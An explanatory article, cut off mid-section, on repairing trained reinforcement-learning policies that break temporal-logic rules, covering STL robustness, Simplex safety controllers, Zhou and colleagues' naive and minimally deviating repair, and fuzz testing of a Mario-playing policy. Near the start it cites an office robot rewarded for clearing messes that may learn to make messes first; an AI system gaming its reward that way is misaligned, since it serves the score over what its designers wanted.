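# Repairing trained reinforcement-learning policies that violate temporal-logic specifications

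## What it means to repair a policy against a temporal-logic specification

Policy repair is the task of changing a trained policy so that it obeys a rule it currently breaks, without training a new policy from scratch and while preserving as much as possible of what the old one did well. A policy, which control engineers call a controller, is a function that maps what an agent observes to the action it takes. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns a policy by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour to collect more numerical rewards. Researchers write the rules, called specifications, in temporal logic, a family of formal languages for stating which sequences of events a system may produce.

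### Why a high reward does not secure a rule

The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the next state (or the odds of each possible next state) once the agent acts, and a reward function. "Markov" means that the current state and action settle those odds, and earlier history adds nothing. Running the policy from some start state yields a trajectory s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

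G = R(s₀, a₀) + γ·R(s₁, a₁) + γ²·R(s₂, a₂) + …

Training searches for the policy parameters (in a neural network, its weights) that make the expected return as large as possible.

That objective does not include any rule the policy must follow. A designer can subtract reward for each violation, but a violation that gains more reward than the penalty removes still raises the return. Because the objective is an average, failure from one start state in a thousand barely changes it, yet a single bad trajectory is enough to violate a "never" requirement. The reward may also be the wrong one. *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (Li, Vasile and Belta, 2016) retells the example of an office robot that is rewarded for every mess it clears away, and so may learn to make a mess first.

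Often the rule is added only after the policy has been trained. In *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2020) trained a policy to drive a simulated car up a hill in few steps. The policy did this well. They then checked whether the car reached the top below a certain speed, and in the runs they plotted, it was never below that speed at the top.

### Formulas about time

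Linear temporal logic, or LTL, dates from 1977, when Amir Pnueli proposed it for reasoning about computer programs. Its raw material is a set of facts that are true or false at each moment, such as "the robot is in office 1". Ordinary connectives (not, and, or, if–then) combine these, and a few operators place them in time: "next", "always" (written □), "eventually" (◇) and "until". Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, give the example of a robot in an office building:

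□◇O₁ ∧ □◇O₂ ∧ □(C_busy → ¬C) ∧ ◇B

The robot must keep returning to both office 1 and office 2 forever, stay out of the conference room whenever people are using it, and visit the break room at least once. The order of the operators matters because "always eventually" requires the robot to keep returning, while "eventually always", ◇□, would require it to go in at some point and stay.

Robots and vehicles also need rules about distances and speeds. Signal temporal logic (STL) replaces the true-or-false facts with thresholds on real-valued quantities and attaches a time interval to each temporal operator. *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) uses STL to require an underwater vehicle scanning a pipe to stay between 10 and 50 metres from the pipe for the next 30 seconds: □[0,30] (y > 10 ∧ y < 50).

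### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists distinguish safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985) formally defined the distinction in *Defining Liveness*. If a run violates a safety property, some finite beginning of it cannot be continued into a run that satisfies the property. For a liveness property, every finite beginning can be continued into a run that satisfies it. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "A until B" combines "A holds at every step before B happens" with "B eventually happens".

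In the office formula, only the conference-room clause is a safety property. A tester who sees the robot walk in on a meeting has refuted that clause, whatever the robot does later. Waiting an hour without seeing the robot visit the break room doesn't refute the break-room clause, because the robot may still go there tomorrow. Adding a deadline, as in "visit the break room within ten minutes", makes that clause a safety property too, because anyone can observe that the time has run out without a visit. However, somebody has to choose the deadline. Li and colleagues criticize this requirement in STL, where a badly chosen bound can rule out a task that the robot's hardware could have finished a little later.

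A repair method that only has to satisfy a safety property can succeed by making the policy useless for its original task. According to the newsletter Computer Things, a system satisfies every safety property "if it just sits there and does nothing". This isn't always true, since a car already moving at speed can violate a safety property by doing nothing. But a car that never leaves the bottom of the valley never breaks a speed limit at the top.

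Many repair studies use only the logic's simplest temporal formula, "always not unsafe", where "unsafe" is a fixed set of states, so they don't deal with order, deadlines or recurrence. Boetius and Leue (2024), in *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*, define a safe trajectory as one that never leaves a given set, and Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, require that the system never enter one. The hill-climbing rule, "always, if position is at least 0.45 then velocity is at most 0.02", also reduces to this form, because it forbids the states with position at least 0.45 and velocity above 0.02, a region that Zhou and colleagues shade as unsafe.

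The problem is still hard because the policy and its environment form a closed loop, in which each action affects the next observation. A car approaching an obstacle may not have hit it yet but already be travelling too fast to avoid it by braking. The repair then has to change an action several steps before the collision.

### Robustness: how far from the rule

A true-or-false verdict gives a repair method little information, so STL also defines robustness, a number that is positive when a trajectory satisfies the formula and negative when it violates it. Its magnitude measures how strongly the trajectory satisfies or violates the formula. Conventions differ on a robustness of exactly zero, which Lu and colleagues count as success.

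The computation follows the structure of the formula. A threshold such as v ≤ 0.02 becomes the margin 0.02 − v. "Not" flips the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest value over time and "eventually" the largest. "If A then B" means "not A, or B", so it takes the larger of A's value with the sign flipped and B's value. For the hill-climbing rule, with position p and velocity v, this gives

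robustness = minimum over time of max(0.45 − p, 0.02 − v).

Take a short trajectory of three states:

| State (p, v) | 0.45 − p | 0.02 − v | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.30, 0.04) | 0.15 | −0.02 | 0.15 |
| (0.44, 0.05) | 0.01 | −0.03 | 0.01 |
| (0.46, 0.05) | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.01 |

The minimum is −0.01, so the trajectory violates the rule. The car exceeds 0.02 in all three states, but this breaks the rule only in the last, where it has passed 0.45.

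The value −0.01 comes from the position, although the car is 0.03 too fast. Taking the larger term selects the smallest correction, which here is to hold the car back by 0.01, to the edge of the top at 0.45, instead of slowing it by 0.03. A method that only increases robustness may hold the car back even further, so that it never reaches the top and fails at its task.

The size of the robustness value also depends on how the quantities are scaled. If position is measured in units a hundred times smaller, the three terms become 15, 1 and −0.03. The robustness is then −0.03 and the velocity term determines it, although the car's behavior hasn't changed. Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic*, point out that when a formula mixes physical units, the maximum compares incompatible quantities and the result has no direct physical meaning.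 They trace this limitation to the standard robustness of STL and suggest dividing each signal by its known operating range. In the simulator, position spans 1.8 and velocity 0.14, so the last state's terms become about −0.006 for position and −0.21 for velocity, and the robustness is −0.006.

Careless normalising can also mislead. In an example with a requirement on speed and engine revolutions, *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) first scales both by one range wide enough for the revolutions. This turns a speed margin of 45 into 45/2100, or about 0.02, which looks like a near miss even though the speed is nowhere near its limit. Such rescaling doesn't change the sign of robustness, but its size is only worth comparing between trajectories that share the same formula and scaling.

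### The repair problem

A repair method starts from three things: the original policy π, a specification, and some evidence that π violates it. Lu and colleagues summarise the usual formulation like this. For every start state s₀, find a repaired policy π′ that

minimises c(s₀, π, π′) subject to rob(s₀, π′) ≥ 0,

where rob is the robustness of the trajectory that π′ produces from s₀, and c is a cost for departing from the original, for example the distance between the old trajectory and the new one.

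Boetius and Leue use a similar constraint but a different objective, seeking the policy with the highest expected return among those that are safe from every start state. The choice of objective depends largely on what the repairer has available, since maximising return requires the reward function. Zhou and colleagues assume that the repairer may have neither the reward function nor the original training data, so they use closeness to the old policy as a proxy for good performance. This is reasonable if the old policy was otherwise good, but less so if it had faults besides the violations.

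A repair may not exist, because the policy has to satisfy the specification from every start state with a single set of weights. Lu and colleagues stress that an adjustment that fixes the policy from one start state can make it violate the specification from another.

Retraining is the obvious alternative, but Boetius and Leue point to the resources it takes, and Kresse and colleagues add that it changes the policy everywhere and may introduce new failures. Fine-tuning the existing weights takes fewer resources and has milder side effects, but it can still change behavior elsewhere because each weight affects the actions in many states. Another option is to leave the network unchanged and replace individual actions at run time, but Lu and colleagues object that the error then persists wherever someone reuses the network. For policies that have an exact equivalent as a Boolean circuit, Kresse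 and colleagues attach a small circuit that corrects the output only in selected cells of the state space.

Engineers can also surround the policy with a shield, a component computed from the specification that blocks or replaces disallowed actions. A shield relies on assumptions about the environment, and when these fail, the specification itself may need to change. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a procedure that first weakens the assumptions until they fit what happened. If no strategy can then meet the specification's guarantees, the procedure weakens those too. This keeps the agent running, but with weaker guarantees than its designers wrote.

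### Evidence of violation, and the gap between tests and proof

The simplest evidence that a policy violates its specification is a counterexample, which Boetius and Leue define as a start state from which the policy reaches an unsafe state. Running the policy many times may reveal one. Some deployed policies are paired with a safety controller, a separate and usually model-based controller that takes over when it predicts a violation. Each takeover identifies a state where the policy chose badly and records a better action. Kresse and colleagues start from a failed proof. They compute a set guaranteed to contain every state the closed loop can reach, and they can start repairing the policy wherever this set overlaps the unsafe region.

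The same tools check the result, and it matters a great deal whether a policy has only passed tests or has been proved correct. Lu and colleagues divided the start states of their underwater vehicle into 2,000 small regions and sampled 100 start states from each. Before any repair, 896 regions contained at least one failure, and their verifier proved the policy correct in 141. In the remaining 963, nearly half, sampling found no failure but the verifier could not prove the policy correct.

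Kresse and colleagues found the same gap in a driving task. The original policy had no unsafe run in 1,000, yet their analysis could not certify it and flagged a possible violation after three time steps. They leave open whether sampling had missed a rare failure or the analysis was too conservative. Such an analysis overestimates by design which states the system can reach, so failing to certify a policy does not show that it is unsafe. A thousand independent runs without a failure, meanwhile, only put the failure rate below roughly 0.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence and only for start states drawn in the same way. If a machine performs the task a thousand times a day, that bound still allows about three failures daily.

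A proof covers all the start states in question, but it holds for a model of the environment and often only up to a fixed number of steps. Papers also use "sound" and "complete" differently, and soundness in one can be close to completeness in another. Boetius and Leue call a search for counterexamples "sound" if it reports only genuine ones, and "complete" if it finds one for every unsafe policy. Lu and colleagues call their verifier "sound" because every region it passes succeeds, and "incomplete" because it rejects some regions that are fine.

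### Three measures of preservation

Researchers measure how much of the original behaviour survives in three main ways. The first is to compare task reward before and after repair, using the return or a stand-in such as the number of steps to the goal. The second is to measure how close the new actions are to the old ones. Zhou and colleagues, for instance, sum the squared difference between the two over the states that the repaired policy visits. The third is to count the start states from which the original policy succeeded and the repaired policy still does. Lu and colleagues turn this last measure into a constraint that rules out any repair that loses a protected region.

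These measures can disagree. Lu and colleagues imagine a care robot that must reach a patient's bed soon after an alarm, and does so from everywhere except the kitchen, where it lingers. If a repair makes the robot succeed from the kitchen but fail from the living room, the average return may stay the same or even rise, and only the count of start states shows the new failure.

Comparing the actions of the original and repaired policies can understate or overstate how much the robot's behavior changes. A slight change of heading at a doorway may send the robot down the wrong corridor, while a large change in a state it never enters has no effect. Counting the start states from which the robot meets the specification treats an arrival with one second to spare the same as one with a minute to spare, so the difference is visible only if the study also reports robustness.

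## Learning from a safety controller's interventions

Each time a safety controller overrides a policy, it supplies a corrected example. Zhou and colleagues used these examples as training data, aiming for a policy that rarely or never needs the controller and still does its task about as well as before.

### A policy with a backup

Control engineers call the pairing of a policy with a safety controller the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its designers wanted a safe way to test new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while it was running. A monitor switches control between a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe and a more cautious one. Engineers must design a new switching rule for each system.

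*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) illustrates such a rule with a ground rover whose backup controller brakes as hard as it can. At speed v and maximum deceleration a, the rover needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. The backup can rule out a collision only if it takes over while the nearest obstacle is farther away than that, so the monitor has to switch before the policy's next action leaves the rover too little room to stop.

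In the traditional design, the backup keeps control permanently once it takes over. Zhou and colleagues' safety controller checks each action separately, so the policy regains control as soon as it proposes an acceptable action. This preserves more of the policy's performance, but control can pass back and forth many times in one run.

### How the safety controller judges an action

The safety controller uses model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead with a model of the system, applies only the first action, and then replans from the next state. It needs a model f that gives the next state, x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t), where u is the action, and a function φ that is zero or negative in safe states and positive in unsafe ones. For an STL rule, φ can be the robustness with its sign flipped. For the hill-climbing rule from the previous section, φ could be the smaller of p − 0.45 and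 v − 0.02, which is positive only when the car is both past the top and too fast.

At each time step, the safety controller works as follows:

1. It simulates the policy for the next T steps. If every simulated state is safe, the policy's action goes ahead.
2. Otherwise it keeps the policy's proposed action as the first step and searches for any T − 1 further actions that keep φ(x_t) ≤ 0 throughout. If it finds some, the proposed action still goes ahead.
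3. If it finds none, it drops the proposed action, searches for any safe sequence of T actions, and applies the first of them.

The two searches are feasibility problems, so the solver only has to satisfy the constraints and has no objective to minimise. This makes them easier to solve than a full control problem, but the substitute actions they produce only have to be safe and may be poor for the task. This matters once a policy starts learning from those actions.

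The search for a substitute can also fail, in which case the model predicts that a violation is inevitable. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the T steps of warning leave time for more drastic measures. Their solver replaces the constraints with steep penalties, so it returns a low-penalty trajectory even when no safe one exists.

A plan with T safe steps does not ensure that another such plan will exist one step later. A car heading for a wall may have exactly T safe steps left and no way to avoid crashing afterward. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023) prevent this in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* by requiring each plan to end in a terminal set, a set of states where a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. One step later, the rest of the old plan followed by one action from that controller is a valid new plan. Zhou and colleagues' searches do not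 have this requirement, so their claim that the pair satisfies the rule everywhere depends on their assumption that a suitable safety controller exists.

### Why frequent switching is costly

If the policy keeps heading for the edge of the safe region, the safety controller repeatedly pushes the system back, and the system oscillates. Control engineers call this chattering. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured it on a Crazyflie 2.0, a real quadrotor drone. With a standard safety filter, their name for a safety controller that changes each action as little as possible, the drone swung back and forth near the boundary by 16.3 centimetres on average. They reduced the swing to 3.6 centimetres with a filter that also minimises the predicted corrections over the next ten steps.

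Chattering can also undermine safety. The filter's guarantee assumes a known limit on the model's error, but the error may exceed that limit during chattering if engineers fitted the model to data without such rapid input changes. A filter that looks only one step ahead may also let the system get very close to the boundary before correcting it violently.

A safety controller can also be too slow to use in real time. In Zhou and colleagues' driving study, the neural network chose an action in 0.0003 seconds, while the safety controller took 0.39 seconds on average to solve its optimisation problem. The car needed a new action every 0.03 seconds, so an average solution took as long as thirteen control intervals. As built, on a desktop computer with an ordinary graphics card, the safety controller could teach a policy offline, where the simulator can pause while the solver works, but it could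 not have guarded a real car on the road. This is perhaps the best practical reason to repair the policy, since a policy that needs no correction can run without the solver.

### Naive repair

Zhou and colleagues first define policy repair as finding weights that make the safety controller intervene as rarely as possible. In symbols, with π_safe(x, u) for the action that the safety controller applies when the policy proposes u in state x, the repaired weights are

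θ* = arg max over θ of E_x[ 1{π_safe(x, π_θ(x)) = π_θ(x)} ],

where 1{…} is 1 if the two actions agree and 0 if they don't. Both the preprint and the conference paper print "arg min" here. Taken literally, that would ask for the policy that the safety controller overrides most often. The next sentence of the paper, which describes a repaired policy whose safety controller "rarely intervenes", makes the intended meaning clear.

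They call the obvious way of pursuing this goal naive repair:

1. Run the policy together with the safety controller and record a batch of trajectories, all of them safe because of the interventions.
2. If the safety controller never intervened in the batch, stop and return the policy.
3. Otherwise, fine-tune the policy by supervised learning on every trajectory recorded so far, so that it learns to choose the action that was actually applied in each state.
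4. Repeat with the new policy, up to a fixed number of rounds.

The training data include the states where the safety controller did not intervene. In those states, the policy trains on its own earlier output, which somewhat helps preserve its old behaviour. But the definition of repair does not refer to the task or the original policy, so a policy that leaves the car at the bottom of the valley would count as a perfect repair.

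Phan and colleagues had already warned that a policy trained to copy the backup may lose performance. Their system retrains the policy by reinforcement learning while the backup is in control, with a large penalty for any action that would have forced a takeover. They compared two ways of training on an inverted pendulum, a pole that the policy has to keep upright. Policies trained on data in which the backup's substitute actions replaced the bad ones still proposed unrecoverable actions in all 1,000 test runs, while policies trained on data that kept the bad actions, with a penalty attached, proposed none. This shows that giving a learning algorithm safe actions may not be enough to teach the policy to avoid unsafe ones, though it does not directly test naive repair, which trains the network to output the substitute action itself.

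A later Simplex design, *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022), also retrains the policy after each takeover, but preferably with the backup controller's actions as samples, because this avoids simulating what the policy would have done. Both systems need a reward function, and Zhou and colleagues object that a suitable one is hard to choose.

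### How much the interventions can cost

To show what a policy may lose by copying the pair, Zhou and colleagues bound the cost of the interventions. Suppose a task lasts H steps and each state costs between 0 and 1. Write η for the expected total cost of a run. Let ε1, ε2 and ε3 be the probabilities that the safety controller intervenes in at least one, at least two and at least three states of a run. If the original policy is optimal for this cost, then

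η(pair) − η(original) ≤ ε1·H + ε2·(H − 1) + ε3·(H − 1)·H/2.

The proof assigns each intervention an excess cost, which is the extra expected cost of taking the substitute action once and then following the original policy. The excess costs along the pair's trajectories add up to the difference in total cost. An action that the safety controller lets through has an excess cost of zero. A substitute at step t can add at most H − t, because only that many steps remain and each has a cost of at most 1. No excess cost is negative, because the original policy is assumed to be optimal and replacing its action therefore can't reduce the expected cost.

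Take H = 100, ε1 = 0.05, ε2 = 0.01 and ε3 = 0.001. The bound is then

0.05·100 + 0.01·99 + 0.001·99·100/2 = 5 + 0.99 + 4.95 = 10.94.

Runs with three or more interventions are fifty times rarer than runs with at least one, yet they contribute almost as much to the total, because the proof allows for an intervention at every step of these runs and adds up 99 + 98 + … + 1 = 4,950. If the task is twice as long and the probabilities stay the same, the three terms become 10, 1.99 and 19.9. The term for one intervention doubles, but the term for three or more roughly quadruples, so it dominates the bound in long tasks.

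The added cost can grow at most linearly with H, because each step costs at most 1. Zhou and colleagues conclude that it can grow with the square of H, but only their bound grows that way. In their deterministic model, a simpler argument gives a smaller bound. From the same start state, the pair and the original policy follow the same path until the first intervention, so their costs differ only in a fraction ε1 of runs, and in those by at most H. The added cost is therefore at most ε1·H, or 5 in the example, whether or not the original policy was optimal.

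The theorem is true, but repeated interventions are less dangerous than it suggests. Its warning is still sound. A policy that copied the pair perfectly would inherit all its losses. Since fine-tuning is never perfect, the policy would probably also differ from the original in other states.

### Minimally deviating repair

The more careful method adds the original policy to the goal. Among all policies that the safety controller would never override, it seeks the one whose actions differ least from the original's. Writing π₀ for the original policy, the problem is to

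minimise E[ e(x, π₀; π_θ) ] subject to π_safe(x, π_θ(x)) = π_θ(x) for every state x,

where e measures the disagreement between the two policies, and the expectation runs over the states that the repaired policy visits. In practice Zhou and colleagues use the squared difference between the two actions, summed over the recorded trajectories:

J = ½ · Σ ‖π_θ(x_t) − π₀(x_t)‖².

This sum comes from imitation learning, in which a policy learns to match an expert. If the original policy's actions carried a little Gaussian noise, the policy would be less likely to produce a trajectory with a larger sum of squared differences. Minimising J therefore means looking for the safe trajectories that the noisy policy would be most likely to produce.

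The difficulty is that J depends on the network's weights while the safety constraint concerns states, and the weights affect the states only through the whole closed loop. Zhou and colleagues get around this by optimising over small changes to the trajectories, from which they then work out the weights. For small changes,

δu_t ≈ (∂π/∂x)·δx_t + (∂π/∂θ)·δθ.

The action changes partly because the car has moved and partly because the weights are different. Suppose a policy changes its steering by 0.2 units for each metre of sideways displacement, and the plan moves the car half a metre inward. The old weights would change the steering by −0.10. If the plan requires a change of −0.14, the new weights have to provide the remaining −0.04.

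Near the current policy, the change in J depends on δθ only through the product (∂π/∂θ)·δθ. The equation above lets them replace that product with δu_t − (∂π/∂x)·δx_t, so the weights drop out. What remains is a trajectory optimisation problem, in which the solver chooses δx and δu at every step to reduce the deviation from the original policy, subject to

δx_{t+1} ≈ (∂f/∂x)·δx_t + (∂f/∂u)·δu_t and φ(x_t + δx_t) ≤ 0.

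The first condition makes the adjusted trajectory follow the model's dynamics, at least approximately, and the second keeps it safe. The full procedure alternates between this step and naive repair:

1. Run naive repair until a whole batch of trajectories needs no intervention. If this never happens, report failure.
2. Solve for the adjustments that bring these trajectories as close as possible to the original policy's behaviour while keeping them safe.
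3. Update the weights, either by solving the linear equations for δθ or by training the network on the adjusted trajectories.
4. Run naive repair again, because the new weights may have made the policy unsafe. If it fails this time, return the last safe policy.
5. Stop when J hardly changes from one round to the next, or after a fixed number of rounds.

Starting from safe trajectories ensures that the optimisation has a solution, since leaving them unchanged satisfies every constraint. But the solver can adjust each trajectory separately, whereas a single network has to produce all of them. The deviation the solver finds is therefore a lower bound that the network may be unable to reach.

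If the safe region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two safe states stays inside it, the solver can find the best adjustment in polynomial time. Otherwise the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Even the hill-climbing rule has an L-shaped safe region, which isn't convex. Zhou and colleagues used a solver that improves a trajectory by small local changes, so it may not find the best adjustment.

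### The hill-climbing car

Zhou and colleagues trained the original hill-climbing policy with proximal policy optimization. The car starts at a random position between −0.6 and −0.4, and the policy sets a force between −1 and 1. Over 1,000 runs with the original policy, the car took 83.8 steps on average to reach the top and arrived too fast.

Both repair methods collected 20 trajectories per round. The naively repaired policy needed 89.3 steps on average and the minimally deviating one 84.9. Naive repair added 5.5 steps, while minimally deviating repair added 1.1, about a fifth as many. With the minimally deviating policy, the car satisfied the speed rule in every reported run, and the safety controller no longer intervened.

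A small loss is plausible here because the rule restricts the car only at the very top of the climb. A rule covering the whole route would probably cause a larger loss. Zhou and colleagues repaired only one trained policy and give no measure of spread, so the experiment doesn't show how much the gap between the methods would vary from one policy to another.

### A car on ice

The driving study used CARLA, an open simulator of urban driving. Zhou and colleagues trained the original policy, a neural network, on recordings of manual driving rather than by reinforcement learning. In the recordings, the driver kept the car at 8 metres per second in the middle of the lane. They placed the car in a roundabout with a frictionless patch of road. The rule was that if the car leaves its lane, it must return within five seconds, which in STL would be □(outside → ◇[0,5] inside).

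Without the simulator's true dynamics, the safety controller predicted the car's motion with a bicycle model, a common simplification that treats each pair of wheels as a single wheel. Its φ compared the car's distance from the middle of the lane with half the lane's width, which tests whether the car is inside the lane at a given moment. The paper doesn't explain how the five-second allowance enters the calculation.

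Under the original policy, the car skidded on the ice, crossed the outer boundary and kept driving outside the lane. With the safety controller's help, it got back into the lane. Naive repair took five rounds of ten trajectories each to produce a policy that needed no intervention, and minimally deviating repair then ran for another 25 rounds.

| Policy | Average speed (m/s) | Lowest speed (m/s) | Average distance from mid-lane (m) | Steps to finish | Variance of speed |
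|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no ice | 8.0 | 7.1 | 0.27 | 396 | 0.53 |
| Original, ice | 8.0 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 420 | 0.79 |
| Original with safety controller, ice | 7.1 | 1.2 | 0.81 | 454 | 2.1 |
| Naive repair, ice | 7.5 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 440 | 2.4 |
| Minimally deviating repair, ice | 7.9 | 5.2 | 0.63 | 413 | 0.73 |

The safety controller halved the average distance from the middle of the lane, but the car slowed almost to a standstill at one point. The naively repaired policy reproduced much of this behaviour, with a lowest speed of 2.4 metres per second and even more variation in speed. The minimally deviating policy stayed closer to the middle of the lane than the original policy with the safety controller, and finished 41 steps, or about 1.2 seconds, sooner. It also finished sooner than the original policy alone on the same ice.

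These results also show why the theorem's optimality assumption is strong. The original policy was trained on ordinary roads and was far from optimal on ice, so the interventions improved its position in the lane but reduced its speed.

Zhou and colleagues also removed the ice and tested both repaired policies on the original roundabout. The naively repaired policy steered inward where the ice had been and briefly crossed the inner boundary, while the minimally deviating policy kept to the middle of the lane. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the naively repaired policy may have overfitted to the icy runs. The network's inputs may have contributed, since they consist of position, velocity and heading, with no direct measure of whether the road is slippery.

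The naively repaired car left the lane on a dry road where the original had driven well. It returned soon enough to satisfy the five-second rule, so it would have passed a check of the specification alone. The study tested only a single patch of ice on one roundabout, so it doesn't show how the repaired policy would cope with ice elsewhere.

### What the method needs, and how far its safety goes

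Minimally deviating repair requires full access to the network because it uses the derivative of the policy's action with respect to both the state and the weights. It therefore cannot repair a policy that its supplier provides only as a sealed program. Naive repair only requires some way to fine-tune the policy.

A usable model is just as important, because its predictions determine when the safety controller intervenes and what the policy learns from it. If the model wrongly predicts that an action is safe, the controller allows it, and the lack of an intervention is then counted as evidence that the repair has worked. The driving study suggests that a rough model can be good enough, but it tested only one mismatch between model and simulator. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues require a plan to stay safe under every model error up to a known limit, which gives a stronger guarantee if the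 limit is right. Without a model, engineers can still monitor the running system for violations and retrain on what they find.

Even with a perfect model, the method establishes safety only with high probability. Naive repair accepts a policy after one batch without interventions. Zhou and colleagues cite the law of large numbers to argue that confidence grows with batch size, but their batches were small. Twenty independent runs without interventions show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that fewer than about 14 per cent of runs would need one, and for ten runs the bound is about 26 per cent. Repeating the test in every round makes a false pass more likely, because a flawed policy gets several chances. A policy that needs an intervention in a tenth of its runs has a 12 per cent chance of passing any single batch of 20. A larger final test on fresh start states would reduce this risk with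 little extra work.

The procedure can also fail to produce a repair. If the safety controller is still intervening when naive repair reaches its limit of rounds, the optimisation has no suitable trajectories to start from, and minimally deviating repair returns nothing. This may happen because the network is too small to represent a safe policy or because, as Lu and colleagues warn, corrections for some start states keep undoing those for others. They wanted to use the method as a baseline in their 2023 preprint but did not receive its code in time.

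### Keeping the safety controller in the training loop

Much of the later work avoids the conflict between policy and safety controller by training them together from the start. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) pass every training action through a safety filter and subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the squared size of the filter's correction. In their simulated and real drone experiments, training with the filter reduced chattering and improved final performance. They caution that a policy may come to depend on the filter and perform poorly without it. The penalty counteracts this but doesn't guarantee that the trained policy will propose only safe actions.

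*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that filtering need not reduce performance in the long run. The proof assumes a perfect filter, which overrides an action only if it would take the system out of the largest set of states in which it can stay safe forever. A policy that is optimal when trained with this filter, and is then run with it, earns as much reward as the best safe policy. This is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' bound because they compare the pair with an original policy that was free to break the rule, while Oh and colleagues compare the filtered policy with the best policy that obeys it.

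The proof covers the policy and filter together. During training, the filter replaces unsafe proposals before they can have unsafe consequences, so training does not particularly discourage the policy from making them. Without the filter, the policy might steer straight into a wall.

Research in 2026 has continued in this direction with neural-network filters. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and deployment, so that robots learn to do the task in ways that avoid unnecessary overrides. *FAITH* (2026) likewise trains the task policy through a learned filter and adds no safety term to the reward. Because that filter only approximates an ideal one, the method's theoretical guarantee doesn't extend to the deployed system.

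All of these methods need a reward function and a new training run, and they leave the filter in place afterwards. Zhou and colleagues' approach is for someone who has only a finished policy and a model of the system, and who can't run a slow solver at every step.

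## Finding failures and safe examples by fuzz testing

Zhou and colleagues' safety controller needs a model of the system to work out a better action. Engineers who have a simulator but no such model can still look for better actions by trial and error. In *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data*, Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues (2024) do this with fuzz testing, which software engineers use to break programs by feeding them many mutated inputs. Tappler and colleagues use it both to find where a policy fails and to produce successful runs that the policy can learn from.

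Their main example is the video game Super Mario Bros. The policy takes the last four screen images as input, converted to greyscale and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, and chooses whether Mario runs or jumps to the right. The specification's only requirement is never to enter an unsafe state (□¬unsafe), meaning one in which Mario loses a life.

The reward shows why a policy might break this rule. Each step earns the distance gained minus the time used. Losing a life subtracts 25 points, the reward for 25 units of distance, and levels are more than two thousand units long. Dying also forfeits the reward for the rest of the level, but near the end almost none is left.

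### One successful run and the dangers beside it

The method starts with a depth-first search that ignores the policy. The search comes from *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler, Cano Córdoba and colleagues, 2022). It takes one action after another until it reaches the goal. If it reaches an unsafe state or one it has already visited, it backs up to the last state with an untried action and tries that instead. In Mario, the search took less than three minutes per level on average.

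The 2022 paper gives a small example with two actions, a and b. The search tries action a from state s₁ and explores four more states without reaching the goal. It returns to s₁, tries b, and gets to s₆ and then s₇. Action a fails again at s₇, but b reaches the goal at s₁₀. The successful run, called the reference run, is s₀, s₁, s₆, s₇, s₁₀. The boundary states are s₁ and s₇, where the search had to turn back.

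A state is bad if every policy starting there ends in an unsafe state with probability 1. A boundary state is not bad itself, but at least one action in it can lead to a bad state. For example, Mario at the edge of a pit can still jump, but if he runs one step further, he can no longer avoid falling in.

The search only approximates this definition. It also backtracks when it returns to a state it has already visited, so some of its boundary states may be harmless. More seriously, it misses every danger where it happened to try the right action first, because it never tries the alternative. If it tries running before jumping, it will find the pits that an agent falls into by running, but not the places where jumping would be fatal.

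Random environments add another gap. The search repeats each action until it has probably seen every possible result. To see an outcome of probability p at least once with confidence c, it needs

log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)

repetitions, which is 22 for p = 0.1 and c = 0.9. But that confidence applies to one outcome of one action. If twenty places along a run each had such a one-in-ten outcome, the chance of seeing all twenty would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent.

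### Breeding varied successes

A single successful run shows only one way past each danger. To get more, Tappler and colleagues use a genetic algorithm, which treats action sequences as a population and breeds new ones from the best. The reference run is the first parent. The algorithm makes a new sequence by inserting, replacing, removing or appending actions, or by joining the beginning of one sequence to the end of another. It then plays each sequence in the game and scores its fitness:

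fitness = weight₁ · (normalised return) + weight₂ · (newly visited states).

Fitter sequences are more likely to become parents. The term for new states stops the population from filling with near-copies of one good run. With a population of 100 and 50 generations, the algorithm plays 5,000 episodes per level. Tappler and colleagues keep the runs that finish the level as demonstrations. Other methods guide their search by STL robustness instead of reward.

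Removing even one action early on shifts the timing of everything after it, so Mario arrives at the next pit at a different speed or position. Many such runs will end in the pit, but the others show how to clear it under these changed conditions, which is useful for a policy that won't arrive exactly as the reference run did.

One team member also played 50 successful runs of each level by hand. Policies trained from scratch on these runs did slightly better in levels 1, 2 and 4 and learned faster in level 3 than those trained on the automatic demonstrations, but the results were mostly similar. Ordinary reinforcement learning without demonstrations hardly progressed in levels 2 and 3.

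### Testing the policy at boundary states

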